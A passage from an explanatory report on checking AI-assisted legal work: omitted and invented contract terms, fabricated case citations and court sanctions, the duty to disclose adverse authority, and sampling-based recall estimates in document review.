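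The section labels that the five agents received did not match the documents, so Fukui corrected them for two documents and repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7. Detection still fell from 87.5% to 15.0%. The set-up may exaggerate the drop, since the agents in one published run spent their last turns discussing an absent colleague instead of the contract. But an agent that sees only one of two clauses cannot notice that they conflict. At least one reviewer therefore needs to read the whole contract, even if another checks it clause by clause.

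### Missing terms and invented terms in AI drafts

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the two-pass design on contract drafting. Several studies test parts of it.

Lauritsen and Westermann (2026), in *In With the Old*, gave GPT-4o lists of requirements and 15 flawed texts, five each of apartment complaints, sale contracts and employment contracts. The model generated questions about whatever was missing and wrote a corrected document from the answers.

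- Omissions: the questions covered every missing item for 14 of the 15 texts.
- Unsupported content: the researchers found no invented facts in the 15 documents, but they did not count elaborations of a known fact. GPT-4o also added signature lines that nobody had requested. It often changed wording that the employment template fixed, and only one of the five employment contracts met the instructions.

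One of their examples shows how an omission can become an unsupported term. A seller writes that the buyer will pick up a car on 20 December. The requirements include a date of sale, but GPT-4o does not ask for one, and its contract states that the sale takes place on 20 December. An auditor that looked for the source of that date would find none, and so would discover the missing question. Checking for justification can thus reveal an omission when a model fills the gap with a guess, but the missing nut warning left no unsupported term to find.

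Guesses also caused errors in an experiment with smart contracts, which are programs that move funds and are not legal agreements. In *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026) had models rebuild existing programs from descriptions, then measured how often the new version handled a transaction as the original did.

| Information given to the model | Transactions handled correctly |
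|---|---|
| Short description | 55.6% |
| Short description and answers to ten checklist questions | 76.0% |
| Complete requirements | 91.0% |

One description did not say who could use the program's functions. The model reserved some of them for an owner, and only 25% of transactions matched the original. The checklist included a question about anything unusual, and the answer, that anyone could use every function, raised the match to 100%. An open question like this can reveal a term that the checklist's author did not foresee.

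Later stages of review added at most about one percentage point, and automatic security rewriting lowered the score by 12.8 points. But the client who answered the questions was played by a model that could read the original program. A real client, such as a bakery owner, would probably give less complete answers.

A pass that looks for missing clauses can also flag clauses that the contract already has. *ContractEval* (2025) measures how often 19 models wrongly answer that a contract has no relevant clause, and reports that models were less accurate on less common or longer clauses. Adding a clause that was wrongly flagged as missing would create a duplicate, which might conflict with the original.

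Models probably notice a missing standard clause more easily than a missing unusual one. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one clause from each contract in a set and asked models who should win a dispute about it. The models often answered correctly from a description of the dispute alone, presumably because the deal followed industry norms. Norms would help a model supply a missing governing-law clause, but not a promise about nuts that two companies made by email.

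The largest of these drafting studies does not count omissions and unsupported clauses separately. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small models write about 8,900 clauses, and a panel of three models graded each clause by its worst defect. The panel rated 23.9% as ready for use and 22.9% as highly problematic or worse. Some clauses had omissions, such as liability limits without exceptions for fraud and dispute clauses that named no governing law. Other clauses went too far, such as one that excluded the provider's liability for any damages under any circumstances. Many prompts targeted known weaknesses, so ordinary requests might produce better results.

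The reliability rates from another benchmark do not separate the two kinds of error either. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a reliable first draft for 73.3% of 30 tasks. The lawyers' overall rate was 56.7%, and the best lawyer's was 70%, one draft fewer than Gemini's.

The design closest to two passes is a system for revising contracts, described in *RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One agent lists the risks in a contract, a second revises the text, and a third checks the revision. All three used the same small Qwen model. GPT-5 graded the results against a list of known risks. By that measure, the system resolved 84.2% of the risks, while a single agent that repeatedly criticised and revised its own work resolved 79.6%.

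Xu and colleagues also found that the reviser changed non-risky clauses 4.2% of the time when the first agent had to quote the text behind each risk, and 18.7% of the time without the quotations. Requiring evidence for every item seems to reduce unjustified edits. But no agent audits the list of risks before the revision starts, so the study doesn't show how many false risks an auditor would remove, or how many real ones it would wrongly remove. A direct test could use *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark that plants ten types of flaw in more than 7,500 contracts.

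### Invented cases and omitted cases

Suppose contaminated flour leads to a lawsuit. The mill's lawyer argues that the $20,000 limit applies and cites five cases. An auditor looks up each one and finds that one does not exist and another concerns a different question, so the lawyer removes both. The state's highest court has ruled that such limits never cover contaminated food, but the brief does not mention that ruling, so the auditor does not find it by checking the citations.

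Courts have punished many lawyers for the first kind of error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over cases that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, lists ten fabricated cases for that lawsuit.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at about 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* shows that American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by October. In Canada, Law360 Canada counted at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026.

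These are counts of discovered errors, so they don't show what share of filings contain one. They may also reflect more lawyers using AI and courts checking more carefully. Tools that retrieve real legal documents reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer models may do better. It also quotes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited," but a brief can meet that requirement and still leave out the most important case.

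Rule 3.3(a)(2) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adapt for their own lawyers, addresses part of this gap. It forbids a lawyer from knowingly failing to disclose a legal authority that meets four conditions:

- It comes from the controlling jurisdiction, so the court has to follow it.
- It is directly adverse to the client's position.
- The lawyer knows about it.
- The opposing lawyer has not disclosed it.

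Lawyers must disclose adverse legal authority even if the other side overlooked it, as the ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* explains. The duty does not require a neutral survey of the law, according to the official comment published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch. The North Carolina State Bar likewise limits the duty to authority that controls the court hearing the case.

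Lawyers should not omit an adverse case just because they think it is weak. The Federal Bar Association's *The FBA Ethics Minute* describes lawyers who left out an appellate decision because they believed they could show it did not apply. The court disagreed with that approach, and their firm paid part of the settlement.

Rule 3.3(a)(2) affects the design of both passes. If an auditor deletes every case that does not support the client's argument, it will delete the cases that the lawyer may have to disclose. It should keep relevant cases whether or not they help the client. The proposer needs to run a separate search for the best cases against the client. If that search misses the ruling on contaminated food, the lawyer might not have broken the rule, which covers only authority the lawyer knows about, but the brief is still incomplete.

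### Sampling the discarded documents

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents from its files. A large case can involve millions of documents, so lawyers use *technology-assisted review*, in which software learns from their decisions and selects the documents most likely to be relevant. The software is the proposer, and any people who then check its selection are the auditors.

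To estimate what the software missed, a team draws a random sample from the documents the software discarded. Suppose the review has found 1,620 relevant documents and discarded 90,000. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find three relevant ones.

1. The share of relevant documents in the sample is 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2%.
2. Applied to the whole pile, that share gives 0.002 × 90,000 = 180 missed documents.
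3. Recall is therefore about 1,620 ÷ (1,620 + 180), or 90%.

Three documents are a thin basis for this estimate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give an exact way to calculate the uncertainty. Let N be the number of discarded documents, n the sample size and m the unknown number of missed documents. The probability that the sample contains at most k of them is

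P(at most k) = Σ C(m, i) · C(N − m, n − i) ÷ C(N, n), for i from 0 to k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The upper limit for m is the largest value at which three or fewer finds would still be reasonably likely. With a threshold of 2.5%, that value is about 520. The corresponding calculation for three or more finds gives a lower limit of about 40. The 95% interval for recall is therefore roughly 76% to 98%.

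A larger sample narrows the range:

| Sample | Relevant documents in it | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3 | 90% | 76% to 98% |
| 6,000 | 12 | 90% | 84% to 94% |

A team might instead want 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, which here means fewer than 180 missed documents. A random sample of 1,486 discarded documents is enough if none of them is relevant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do this with far fewer, even one that chooses each document based on the previous ones. The number needed grows in proportion to the size of the discarded pile divided by the number of misses to rule out.

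Reading more of the selected documents cannot replace this sample, just as judging the words in an answer key could not show that no words were missing from it.

The calculation also assumes that the team fixed its selection method before it looked at the sample. If lawyers use the three missed documents to improve the search, they need a new sample to measure the improved version.

### Language models in document review

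The calculation also assumes that the lawyers' labels are correct, which is doubtful. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a test by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. An expert had labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Redgrave reported a recall of 87.7% for aiR, a tool based on a language model, and 64.4% for RAL, an older machine-learning tool. The 95% intervals were 77.9% to 94.2% for aiR and 52.3% to 75.3% for RAL.

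That comparison was unfair because contract lawyers had filtered RAL's selection but not aiR's. Applying the same treatment to both gives a different picture:

| Tool | Recall without the lawyers' filter | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| RAL | 97.2% | 64% |

The human auditors removed about a third of the relevant documents that either tool had found. RAL's advantage without the filter means little because RAL had forwarded 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, whereas aiR, judging by its precision of 28.6%, forwarded only about 10,000. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the two tools are comparable. They also report that an older method trained on 2,000 labelled documents performed about as well as aiR, although they developed that method themselves. All of these results come from one well-publicised case.

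The lawyers were not necessarily wrong about the lost documents. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers accepted. They agreed on only 32% of the documents that either side called relevant. Even one person's judgments change over time. In an earlier study, two sets of labels from the same expert overlapped by 60% to 81%.

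Such disagreement has a large effect on a small sample. If a second lawyer rejected one of the three relevant documents in the example, the estimate would fall to 120 missed documents and recall would rise to 93%. If the second lawyer instead judged a fourth document relevant, recall would fall to 87%. A recall figure for document review therefore needs to be reported with its sampling interval and with who judged relevance.

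### What a sample cannot reach

Sampling works for discarded documents because every missed document is in the discard pile, and a random sample has a known chance of including it. The team has to recognise a missed document when it appears in the sample, but doesn't have to guess beforehand what it looks like.

Even when a collection is finite, a random sample can easily miss the one item that matters. Published court decisions could also be sampled, but if one adverse ruling is among 100,000 decisions, a random sample of 1,500 has a 1.5% chance of including it. The mill's lawyer needs that ruling, not an estimate of how many are missing, so a targeted search is more useful. The same is true if one of the 180 missed documents is a decisive memo.

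For a contract, a team can sometimes create a finite pool to sample from. If a deal took thousands of emails, lawyers could draw a random sample of them and check whether the draft contains every term agreed in it. This would estimate how many agreed terms are missing, and it might turn up the nut warning. However large the sample, it would not reveal the missing clause on a failed harvest, because no email mentions one. Someone has to think of that risk or find it in another source, such as a different supply contract or the record of an earlier dispute.
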